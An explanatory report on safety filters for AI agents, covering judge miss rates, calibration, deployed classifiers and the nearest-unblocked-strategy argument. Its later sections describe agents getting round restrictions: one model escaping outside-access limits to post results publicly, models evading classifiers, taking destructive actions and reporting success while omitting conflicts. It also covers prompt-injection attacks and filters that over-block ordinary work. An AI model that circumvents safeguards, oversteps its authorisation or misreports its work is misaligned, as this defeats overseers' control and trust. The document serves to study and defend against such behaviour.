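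One proposed filter runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then gives the judge a report of what changed. It blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1% of their safe counterparts. Without the report, the same judge blocked 61.8% of the safe counterparts. Giving the judge a model's prediction of the effects reduced harm about as much as giving it the report, but the judge still blocked 61.8% of the safe counterparts, probably because a prediction left the effects uncertain.

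Sometimes the judge isn't told who asked for the action. Ray presented each of 123 tool calls twice, once with the instruction coming from the user and once with the same instruction coming from a tool's output, which has no authority. A judge that sees only the call has to guess whether it was authorised. Given the context, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised version as riskier 97% of the time, counting ties as half, while a 3-billion-parameter model did so only 56% of the time. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) found a similar spread among three guards, which judged both cases correctly in 4, 20 and 23 of 24 pairs.

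### Many chances to miss

A miss rate applies to one action, but an agent may take hundreds, and the risks add up as they did for the shield that limited only the risk of each action. If the agent proposes H violations in a row and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

The table applies this to a simulated judge that Ray uses. The judge's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for compliant actions and 2.5 for violations.

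| Miss rate per violation | False-block rate | Chance that at least one of 20 violations gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 88% |
| 5% | 20% | 64% |
| 1% | 43% | 18% |
| 0.26% | 62% | 5% |

A filter that misses 5% of violations will probably let through at least one of 20 violations. To reduce the chance of missing any of the 20 to 5%, this filter has to block 62% of harmless actions.

Most agents propose violations much less often than this. If each action is a violation with probability q, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ. With one violation per 100 actions and a miss rate of 5%, the risk is 1% over 20 actions and 39% over 1,000.

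The independence assumption also matters, because a judge that misses a deletion once may well miss the same deletion every time. A few types of violation could then account for most of the risk, and the average miss rate would be a poor predictor of the risk in any particular task.

### Calibrating the threshold

The table assumes that the score distributions are known. For a real judge, someone has to choose the threshold from examples. Conformal calibration can do this without assuming a particular shape for the distributions.

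To keep the miss rate at or below a target τ, the designer collects n violating actions, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)·τ, rounded down.

If a new violation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 positions among their sorted scores. The filter misses the violation only if its score falls below the k-th smallest example score. The probability of this is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than τ.

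When k rounds down to zero, no threshold qualifies and the filter has to block everything. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 examples of violations. Ray sets τ = δ/H to keep the risk over a whole task of H steps at or below δ, so a 5% limit over 20 steps needs at least 399 examples. With exactly 399, the threshold is their lowest score, so if the judge rates one of those violations as harmless, the filter will block nearly everything.

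Calibrating on whole recorded tasks avoids dividing by H, but the recorded tasks must then resemble deployment tasks from beginning to end. With either method, the guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of calibration examples, so an unlucky set can produce a filter whose miss rate exceeds the target.

Ray tested 23 judges, from small open models to large commercial ones, on 132 items from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the text that an agent's tools return. Ordinary user requests made up 97 of the items, and attackers' goals made up the other 35. The judges were given only the instructions, without tool calls or context, so the results may not carry over to a filter that gets both.

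At a 5% target, all 23 filters blocked everything because each calibration used half of the items, which left at most 18 violations, one fewer than that target requires. With a 10% target, the filter based on the open model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of attacks and blocked 78% of ordinary requests. With a 20% target, it missed about 14% of attacks, but the uncertainty range extended to 26%, so the test couldn't confirm that the filter met the target.

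More data would make it possible to rule lower thresholds in or out, but it wouldn't make the judges better at telling attacks from ordinary requests. Given one of each, they ranked the attack as riskier between 66% and 86% of the time, and larger models weren't consistently better. The simulated judge in the table would rank the attack as riskier 96% of the time, but it still had to block most harmless actions to be safe over 20 steps.

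Calibration also relies on examples that resemble what the filter will meet in use. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) rewrote structured tool calls as shell commands with the same effects, and the false-block rates of four out of five specialised guards rose by 21 to 47 points. Judges also tend to get worse when someone tampers with the text they receive, so a guarantee based on ordinary examples doesn't cover attacks.

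### How blocking changes the next proposal

When a filter blocks a real agent's action, the agent proposes another one, so the filter's decisions affect which actions reach it. The analysis so far has assumed that they don't.

Ray uses a small example to show that testing an agent without the filter is not enough. Two agents, A and B, each break a rule with their first action half the time, and the judge gives every action the same score. If the first action runs, the second is always harmless, so without the filter both agents break the rule equally often. If the filter blocks the first action, A's next proposal is still harmless, but B's breaks the rule half the time.

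A and B behave identically without a filter, so no number of unfiltered runs could distinguish them. But a filter that must prevent every violation has to block the first action of both agents, and then B's second action as well. On average, it blocks half a harmless action per run for A and one for B.

If the designer knows how the agent responds to blocking, the filter can take that into account. Ray solves a two-step case exactly, with the risk limited to 5%. The best filter that remembers the score of the first proposal blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run. The best filter without that memory blocks 0.86, and the best with one fixed threshold blocks 1.14. Nobody has a model of how a general-purpose agent responds to blocking, so the practical alternative is to test the agent with the filter running.

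Ray did this with a 7-billion-parameter agent on AgentDojo, using two judges and 949 runs for each condition.

| Filter | Successful attacks | Calls stopped | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The stricter filter prevented most of the attacks by stopping most calls of any kind. In 560 of the 949 runs, the agent worked in an office environment where no attack succeeded even without a filter. The stricter filter stopped 85% of calls there, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3% with no safety benefit. The lighter filter interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks wasn't statistically significant.

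Gemma-2-9B, which had been among the better judges in the test on fixed items, did no better in use. At its strictest setting on banking tasks, it stopped 35% of calls, while attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144. A good score on fixed items therefore isn't enough to choose a filter. Ray tried only three thresholds, all of them high, so this result doesn't prove that the test on fixed items was misleading.

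Ray also reran 389 of the attack scenarios and compared each one with and without filtering. With the strict filter, 34 attacks succeeded only when the filter was absent and 5 only when it was present. With the lighter filter, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a filter as proof that blocking can lead an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided.

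That could well happen, but the evidence for it is weaker than Ray suggests. On these same scenarios, the agent without a filter fell for 45 attacks in the first experiment and 38 in the second. Since the results vary this much by themselves, chance could explain some or all of the five. Running each scenario several times in both conditions would settle it.

### Classifiers in deployed coding agents

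Developers of coding agents face the same trade-off with much stronger models. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that always permits some actions, such as reading files and editing files inside the project. A classifier checks the rest in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same input before deciding.

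*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. A separate model reviews only Codex's requests to act outside those limits.

| Filter | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first stage only | 6.6% of real overeager actions, 1.8% of synthetic data leaks | 8.5% of ordinary calls |
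| Claude Code, both stages | 17% of real overeager actions, 5.7% of synthetic data leaks | 0.4% of ordinary calls |
| Codex Auto-review | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections | At most 0.9% of reviewed requests |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a credential it happened to find. The figures for the two products aren't comparable, because the companies used different test cases. OpenAI also didn't publish a false-block rate. The 0.9% is the share of requests the reviewer refused, and some of those refusals may have been correct.

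Adding the second stage made Claude Code's filter about 20 times less likely to block an ordinary call but more than twice as likely to miss an overeager one. The resulting 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. With 52 examples, conformal calibration couldn't certify a miss rate below about 2% per action, so a 5% limit for a whole task would cover at most two actions.

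Suppose that one call in 1,000 is overeager. This number is invented, and the real one may be very different. At these rates, the filter would have about a 16% chance of letting at least one overeager action through over 1,000 calls. It would also block about four harmless calls, so roughly five in six of its blocks would be mistakes. When violations are rare, most of a filter's blocks will usually be mistakes even if its false-block rate is low.

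Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the history of a shared branch, but the classifier may treat the request as permission.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue for its actions, and removes tool outputs because they may contain an attacker's instructions. Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. This doesn't contradict Ray's theory that the best possible judge can't get worse with more information, because the classifier is not the best possible judge. Removing the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the filter then blocked things that users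 had plainly asked for.

More information did help when Anthropic chose it carefully. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell to 7% after engineers gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never received, so the improvement wasn't limited to known cases.

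Anthropic also commissioned a test in which testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each per model. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the filter on. But Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% without it, so we can learn very little about the filter from this result. Filtering made a clear difference for Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review.

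Wu and colleagues, who are outside Anthropic, tested Claude Code's filter with an agent and a classifier model from other companies, so their results reflect the filter's design more than the product Anthropic ships. On 682 coding tasks with various dangers, harm occurred in 14.8% with the filter and 19.7% with no approval step. When the harm was hidden inside a tool, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%. Wu and colleagues also tested their own filter, which observes an action's effects in a trial run before deciding whether to allow it. With that filter, harm occurred in 6.7% of the 682 tasks and in 7.8% of cases where it was hidden inside a tool. The filter relies on blocking network access during the trial run, because it couldn't undo an email or a payment.

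Neither company presents its filter as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They add that the reviewer isn't meant to stop a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed. Use is spreading nonetheless, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions on every plan now start with Anthropic's filter enabled in the terminal and the editor VS Code.

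### What happens after a refusal

If most blocks are mistakes, the agent has to be able to continue after one. Claude Code and Codex both give the agent a reason for the refusal and tell it to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. Claude Code hands over to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Codex stops after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. The user can then approve one exact action for a single retry, but the reviewer may refuse it again.

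Refusals are rare in practice. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, Codex handled 9,280 within the sandbox and asked to act outside it for the other 720. The reviewer refused seven of these requests. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

Filtering seems to work better when agents are told why an action was refused. In Sankar and colleagues' experiment, the filter blocked 983 calls when agents received only a refusal, and 719 when the refusal included the broken rule and a suggestion for what to do. The share of refused actions that agents later carried out properly, for example after getting the customer's confirmation, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the filter, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explained refusals, although the difference between the two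 kinds of refusal could be due to chance.

*ToolSafe* (2026) found that ending the run at the first sign of an attack noticeably reduced how many ordinary tasks agents completed, while giving the agent feedback improved both safety and task completion. *RAIL Guard* (2026) found that none of 31 revised plans contained a different harmful call. But that is a small sample, and the agents had no particular reason to look for a way round the filter.

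A judge's verdict can also be advisory. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), agents worked on multi-step projects in which they had to avoid repeating finished steps or carrying out cancelled ones. An agent with 235 billion parameters completed 38% of projects without error when it had only the conversation to work from. The rate rose to 55% with an accurate checklist, 84% with an instruction at each turn, and 98% when a filter also refused wrong steps.

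The filter did so well because a program could check from the record whether a step was finished. In another benchmark, the agent had to recognise from free text when to act, and the filter relied on a model for that judgement. Enforcing the model's verdicts made a 35-billion-parameter agent perform worse than it did with no help, while showing the agent the record worked at least as well as any form of enforcement. For judgements like these, a warning that the agent can overrule may be better than a block, as long as a mistake by the agent wouldn't do too much harm.

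## Why a capable agent moves to the nearest strategy that is not blocked

A block stops one action, but the agent still has the goal that led it to propose that action. If another route to the goal is open, the agent may take it, and that route may do the same harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, made this argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained technical ideas.

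His example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. While it is weak, it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it can think of more options and starts planning to give people heroin. Its programmers notice in time and add a large penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on their list, and it plans research into a new one. After further patches, it considers building a machine to give people drugs, then paying humans to do it, then running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers penalise that too, and the AI goes back to helping with the garbage. The patches seem to have worked until the AI is too capable for anyone to edit, and it notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce opiates directly.

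Every patch blocks what it was written to block. But options similar to heroin score well for the same reason heroin did, so the AI switches to one that narrowly escapes the patch. The quiet period before the last step lasts only until the AI can think of something new, so it isn't evidence that the programmers solved the problem.

The programmers in this story put penalties in the AI's objective rather than using a separate filter. So constraint-aware optimisation has the same weakness as output filtering if the constraint is a list of known bad cases.

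Yudkowsky expects this pattern only when the agent searches for ways to reach a goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the close variants of a forbidden option, and the programmers lack an exact definition of what they want. Noughts and crosses is too simple, because anyone can check that no other square works like the centre. Chess is rich enough, but a program can recognise checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep patching the definition of winning. The disk with its four actions resembles noughts and crosses, while an agent with a command line is much closer to the happiness example.

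Yudkowsky notes that when a law forbids a profitable practice, businesses often move to a similar one that barely complies. A comment under Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives an early example in software. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which devised strategies for a naval wargame, several times found a new strategy close to one that a rule change had just excluded.

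Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that he mostly agreed but doubted that reasonable people would build such a system. Maximising something while excluding bad solutions with ad hoc penalties looked to him "totally doomed". Yudkowsky suggested that he expected advanced agents to maximise something over a rich space of options, and that Christiano didn't. It isn't clear from today's agents who is right. Nobody writes an explicit utility function for a language model, but a developer who gives one a task and a list of forbidden commands is still asking it to do X without doing Y. Yudkowsky's argument applies to the extent that the agent searches for ways to do X.

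### The gap between "allowed" and "safe"

Let K be the set of strategies the agent can find, A the strategies that the filter allows, and S the strategies that are safe. V(x) is the value of strategy x by the agent's own measure. An agent that maximises value picks

x* = the strategy in K ∩ A with the highest V(x).

The gap contains every strategy that is allowed but not safe, written A \ S. Ignoring ties, harm follows exactly when

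highest V in K ∩ (A \ S) > highest V in K ∩ A ∩ S.

A gap does no harm if the agent can't find a strategy in it, or has a safe strategy that it values more.

Suppose the agent can find these three strategies:

| Strategy | Value to the agent | Harmful? | Does the filter block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Close variant | 9.7 | Yes | No |
| Harmless alternative | 7 | No | No |

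Without a filter, the agent picks the strategy worth 10. With the filter, it picks the variant worth 9.7, so the block lowers the agent's payoff by 0.3 and prevents no harm. A rule against the variant would lead the agent to the harmless alternative only if the rules also block every other harmful strategy it can find that is worth more than 7.

Even with no further rules, the agent would choose the harmless alternative if its objective included a penalty of more than 2.7 for the harm itself, however the agent caused it. Finding a harmless strategy worth more than 9.7 would also work. This may partly explain why agents do better when a refusal comes with a suggestion, as they did in Sankar and colleagues' experiment.

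Language models don't always pick the highest-value strategy, which weakens the effect without removing it. Suppose a model would choose the three strategies with probabilities of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.35. If the filter masks the first and rescales the others, the model picks the close variant 12.5% of the time. The filter cuts the total chance of harm from 65% to 12.5%, whereas with a strict maximiser it did not reduce it at all, but it also makes the variant two and a half times as likely.

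### Rules about names and rules about results

At d = 70, an uncompressed copy would take the disk to 94, above the safe set's limit of 90. Suppose an engineer forbids "uncompressed copy" at d = 70, but the agent also has a backup tool that moves nearly as many files and adds 23 points. The rule doesn't cover the backup tool, so the agent uses it and takes the disk to 93, which is also a doomed state.

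Capping the disk's next level at 90 blocks both tools but still permits a compressed copy, which ends at 80. The engineer doesn't need to know every way to fill a disk to write this rule.

Real permission rules have the same weakness. Users of Claude Code can require confirmation before it runs a named command, such as one that sends code to a shared repository. Anthropic warns in its documentation that such a rule doesn't match the same operation written another way, so the agent can carry it out without confirmation.

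*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example involving money transfers. The policy allowed at most $1,000 per transaction, and the task called for $2,000. Without tools, the model refused. With tools and no block, it transferred the full amount in transactions that each stayed within the limit. A running total for each recipient, like the one in Ray's example of a money-transfer assistant, would have caught this.

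A rule about results depends on the filter predicting those results accurately. If the filter's model wrongly lists the backup tool as adding 10 points, the filter predicts a level of 80 and lets the tool run. One precaution is to refuse any tool until someone has described its effects. This follows Yudkowsky's conclusion that an AI should work within categories people have actively approved, rather than being free to do anything nobody has yet forbidden.

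Lists of approved commands can also be too broad. Anthropic found that in June 2026, 43% of active command-line users of Claude Code had approved a general interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost any command. Their lists therefore gave them little more protection than having no list.

### Projection filters

A projection filter looks for the nearest unblocked action itself, because that is what it runs in place of a forbidden proposal.

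In the earlier disk example, d is 70 and the rule names only "uncompressed copy". When the agent proposes an uncompressed copy, the filter substitutes the permitted action with the closest net change in d. That action is the backup tool, which adds 23 points instead of 24. The filter's substitution therefore dooms the disk even if the agent isn't looking for a loophole. If the rule instead limited the resulting level of d, the same filter would choose the compressed copy.

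Projection makes the smallest possible correction, so it is harmless only if the boundary is in the right place. The robot approaching a wall may drive at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, and the filter reduces any faster proposal to exactly 5. If worn brakes have lowered the true safe speed to 4.5, every such correction is unsafe. A fallback action well inside the boundary, such as stopping, is less sensitive to an error of this size, but it interferes more with what the agent proposed.

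### Learning the rule behind the patches

Armstrong describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases, so next time it breaks a blue one. When they forbid that too, it breaks a red one. Armstrong reasons that the robot must have valued the original behaviour highly to attempt it, so it probably values some similar behaviours highly too.

He proposes that the robot treat the patches as examples and work out what they have in common, which is that it shouldn't break vases. He hopes that this could go much further. From rules against vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people, an AI might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He leaves open whether any collection of patches is rich enough for this, and whether the AI would instead learn to manipulate the people who write them. (Armstrong later commented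 that he no longer really agreed with the post.)

One commenter argued that neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their data, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule that also depends on colour. Another pointed out that the simplest rule can be wrong. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get them to press the button" fits the data and may be simpler than what they intended. A third thought the vase example was unrealistic because a child whose grandfather scolds him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break other things.

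Recent experience gives the proposal some support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model, trained to work alone for very long periods, that repeatedly tried to get round restrictions during internal use. OpenAI built tests from these incidents and found that better test results went with safer behaviour in deployment, so lessons from particular failures carried over to other cases, at least to some extent. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training this skill helped. Some of the violations may therefore have come from forgetting a rule rather than looking for a way round it.

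But an agent can know a rule and still break it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Analysis of the model's internals indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive as it took them. Inferring the general rule from examples wouldn't have helped in those cases, because the model already had the relevant concept. In the formal version, a learned rule changes the agent's choice only if it lowers V for harmful strategies or a filter uses it to shrink A.

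Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes a similar objection to OpenAI's repairs in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. He doubts that forgetting was the main cause, and argues that the new safeguards mostly catch attempts without removing the motive for them. If developers keep patching individual incidents, he expects more capable models to find routes the patches don't cover. OpenAI's tests don't refute this, because they covered one model and its safeguards at one level of capability.

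### Bounds that already cover a searching agent

Formal shields are a good answer to Yudkowsky's argument because Baheri and Wei's bound on risk holds for every agent behind the shield, even one that searches for gaps as hard as it can. Nobody has to guess which strategies the agent might try. A searching agent can push the actual risk up towards the bound, while a careless one might stay far below it, but neither can exceed the bound if its assumptions hold.

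The agent can then exploit gaps in the model of the world and the definition of harm, rather than gaps in the list of forbidden strategies. In the real world, a strategy can have a result that the engineers didn't list or cause a harm that they didn't define. In the table of three strategies, the variant worth 9.7 could be one whose harm the model doesn't represent. The agent would then choose that variant even though the shield's proof was correct.

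Search also increases the harm that rare errors in the model can do. Suppose the model is wrong about one strategy in 1,000. An agent that chose strategies at random would rarely choose that one. But if the model wrongly classifies an unusually valuable strategy as safe, an agent that compares all 1,000 will choose it every time.

The change is still an improvement, because a model of a file system is far smaller than the set of things an agent might do with it, and engineers can check the model before deployment. The model of the disk needed only one number and the effect of each tool. For an agent that writes to customers or negotiates prices, the model has to include how people react, and engineers will find it much harder to tell what the model leaves out.

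### Planning, retrying and training

An agent can find an unblocked strategy by planning, either comparing strategies before it proposes anything or changing its plan in response to a refusal. Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about this kind of search within a task.

Retrying can select for harmful actions that the judge misses, even if the agent does no planning. If an agent keeps proposing variants at random, the judge blocks those it recognises as harmful, so any harmful action that runs is one it misclassified. Training can have a similar effect over many tasks. If it rewards runs in which a harmful variant got past the judge, the agent may later propose such variants on its first attempt.

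The arithmetic of retries is simple if the judge's errors are independent. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 harmful variants passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The table compares this with the opposite extreme, in which the judge always gives every variant the same verdict.

| Harmful variants proposed | Chance that one passes if errors are independent | If every variant gets the same verdict |
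|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |

Real errors lie between these extremes, because close variants look alike to a judge and tend to get the same verdict. Each refusal also gives a capable agent some information about what the judge objects to, which it can use to choose its next variant, so its later proposals may be more likely to pass than its first.

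Figures in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 show how strongly failures can cluster. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan tried to hijack the agent with hidden instructions, making 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With an extra safeguard that scans what the agent reads, 2.05% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. These successes occurred in only 18 scenarios, compared with the roughly 39 expected if they had been independent and equally likely in every scenario.

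In a test on agents that operate a computer through its screen, the attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in five of 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally easy to attack, the chance of all five successes falling in the same one would have been about 1 in 38,000. Both tests are only indirect evidence about a judge that faces a persistent agent, because an outside attacker did the searching and the results depend on the model as well as the safeguards. But they support the earlier concern that an average miss rate is a poor guide to the risk in any particular task.

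Developers can limit the number of retries. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guard that explains each refusal and lets the agent try again up to a set number of times, then blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. Claude Code's limits are three refusals in a row and twenty in a session. If the guard misses 1% of harmful variants and its errors are independent, an agent has about a 3% chance of getting one through under the first limit and about an 18% chance under the second.

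A cap on retries does not stop an agent from planning around the filter. If an agent can think of 100 harmful variants and predict exactly which ones the judge would pass, it has the same 63% chance of getting one through on its first proposal, and the filter never records a refusal.

### What agents do after a refusal

Developers have published a little about how deployed agents respond to restrictions. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop at a restriction and return to the user, but that its long-running model "often kept trying". In one case, that model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. After about an hour of trying, it got past the restrictions on outside access and posted the results publicly.

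OpenAI didn't publish a rate for this behaviour. It paused internal access and added a monitor that reviews the whole run, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

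In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). The rate for Mythos 5 was comparable, and in September Anthropic gave the same upper limit for Mythos 5.1. In all these cases the attempts served the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of a separate goal. This fits Yudkowsky's account quite well, since he assumes only that the agent is still trying to finish what it started, not that it aims to do harm.

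Anthropic's figure of 0.01% of completions is small partly because most completions never meet a restriction. The relevant figure for the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument is the share of refusals that led to a workaround. OpenAI's sample of 10,000 Codex actions contained seven refusals. If Claude met refusals at about the same rate, 0.01% of completions would mean one workaround for every seven refusals. The two companies count different things, so this isn't an estimate of the real share, but Anthropic's figure doesn't rule out a share that large.

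None of the seven refusals in the OpenAI sample led to a workaround. That is encouraging, but with so few cases, the true workaround rate could be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence.

*DelegationBench* (2026) gives agents a policy and a task, and they must decide whether to act or ask. After a denial, no model took the denied action in any of 268 episodes. When the policy required approval, the models acted without it in only 2 of 600 cases. These results are good evidence that current models respect an explicit no. They are weaker evidence that models avoid close variants of a denied action, because the test counted whether the model took the denied action itself.

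*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tracked how runs ended after a guard blocked an agent's proposal. The guard stopped 13 unauthorised proposals, and 12 of those runs then reached the outcome the user had authorised. For these agents, the best remaining strategy was usually the authorised one. The guard also wrongly stopped nine proposals that were equivalent to what the user had authorised, and none of those runs recovered.

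Agents seem to behave worse when they have no acceptable way to finish a task. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested this with coding agents that faced a lasting barrier. The agents nearly always gathered enough evidence that the barrier would remain, yet in 33.5% of runs they continued until they had used all 80 permitted steps. About half of the runs ended as they should have, with a report that the work was unverified. Dangerous workarounds were much less common. Only 3.8% of runs contained an unsafe request, though the figure was 18.0% for the worst model.

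An agent that seems persistent may also just be repeating itself. With Sankar and colleagues' filter, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 tries per action. Explaining the refusals reduced this to 1.4. Repeating a call can't get past a filter that checks an exact rule against the same record, because the result will be the same every time, but it might get past a judge whose verdicts vary between attempts.

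Instructions can change how often agents consult the user. *ClashBench* (2026) gave agents tasks that conflicted with other work running in the same environment. Adding a sentence that asked them to avoid affecting that work reduced interventions without permission by 6.7 percentage points and increased the share of runs in which they raised the conflict with the user by 4.9 points. Adding a sentence that authorised them to stop other processes increased interventions by 8.0 points and reduced the share of runs in which they consulted the user by 3.5 points.

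The agent reported success without mentioning the conflict or what it had done about it in about a third of the runs that qualified for a separate check, whatever the instruction. A developer who counted workarounds from agents' final messages would therefore miss many. Better figures may take time, since many benchmarks don't cover this stage. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), for example, tests whether agents recognise when an action is allowed, but doesn't yet score what they do after a denial.

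### Capability and respect for limits

In the formal version, a more capable agent has a larger K, so it can find better strategies in the gap but also better safe ones. The argument therefore doesn't imply that greater capability always makes things worse. If the agent's best safe strategy is as good as anything in the gap, it has no reason to use the gap.

Some evidence suggests that more capable agents do less accidental harm, since a model that understands its task better will make fewer mistakes. But this doesn't tell us what an agent would do if a rule stood between it and its goal. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reran 690 office tasks in which an agent can do accidental harm, for example by sending a message to the wrong recipient. GPT-4 had caused such harm in 26% of tasks, while Claude Fable 5 did so in 1.9%. Fable 5 also completed 98% of the tasks, against 43% for GPT-4, although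 GPT-4's results came from an earlier version of the test.

Developers' own assessments bear more directly on that question. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was less aligned than its more capable recent models in the Opus and Mythos classes. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's most capable model when it came out in September 2026, and OpenAI described it as its most aligned model too, and as good at respecting the boundaries of a task. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less than any model it had released before.

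The same assessment of Mythos 5.1 shows why a single ranking can mislead. The model was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass human approval, but less willing than Mythos 5. It was also slightly worse than Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour overall, despite being more capable.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found a clearer exception. It gave agents a search tool that refused when its documents couldn't answer the question. With this tool, three agents based on two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer in 83.7% of such cases, up from 24.4%. For the larger Claude models Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. An instruction in the prompt worked better on these two, raising it to 17.3%. So a developer can't assume that a more capable model will take a tool's refusal as final. Getting round a safety block is much more serious than giving a wrong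 answer, though, and the larger models may treat the two quite differently.

Low rates in weaker models are also ambiguous. OpenAI's earlier models gave up on posting results outside the sandbox, but they were less persistent and hadn't found a way out. Their record doesn't show whether they would have stopped if they had found one.

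## Training the agent with the constraint in view

Most of the filters described so far check proposals from an agent that learned without them. A developer who controls the training can instead put the limit into the objective, or train the agent with the filter already running. Either approach can recover performance lost when a filter is added only at deployment. But both rely on some measure of harm, and the agent tends to learn to exploit whatever that measure misses.

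### A price on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process limits the policy's expected total cost C(π) to a budget b. The weight λ that training puts on this cost is called a Lagrange multiplier, and it works like a price. It turns the problem of maximising J(π) within the budget into a single objective:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(C(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

Training adjusts the policy to increase L. After each batch of runs, it also updates the price:

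λ ← max(0, λ + η·(estimated C(π) − b)),

where η is a small step size. If the runs cost more than the budget allows, the price rises and the policy becomes more careful. If they cost less, the price falls. At the solution, either the policy uses the whole budget or the price is zero, because a limit that the policy would respect anyway doesn't need a price.

Suppose a file-copying agent has two policies. The careful one moves 75 files per task and never overflows the disk. The hasty one moves 90 files per task but overflows the disk in 5% of tasks. The constraint allows overflows in at most 1% of tasks on average. The best solution is to choose a policy at random before each task, using the hasty one with probability 1/5. This moves 78 files per task on average and exactly meets the 1% limit.

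This solution corresponds to a penalty of 300 files per overflow, which makes the two policies equally good (90 − 300 × 0.05 = 75). If the penalty is slightly lower, the hasty policy is better for every task, and if it is slightly higher, the careful one is. Training can therefore swing between too much risk and too little. Some of the standard methods that Oh and colleagues list use techniques from control engineering to stabilise the penalty.

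Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, includes the cost limit in each update instead of relying on a gradually adjusted penalty. Each update seeks the policy with the largest estimated gain in reward among those that are close to the current policy and have an estimated cost within the limit. The steps are small because the estimates are reliable only near the current policy. An update can still exceed the limit if the cost estimate is wrong.

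### What an expected budget permits

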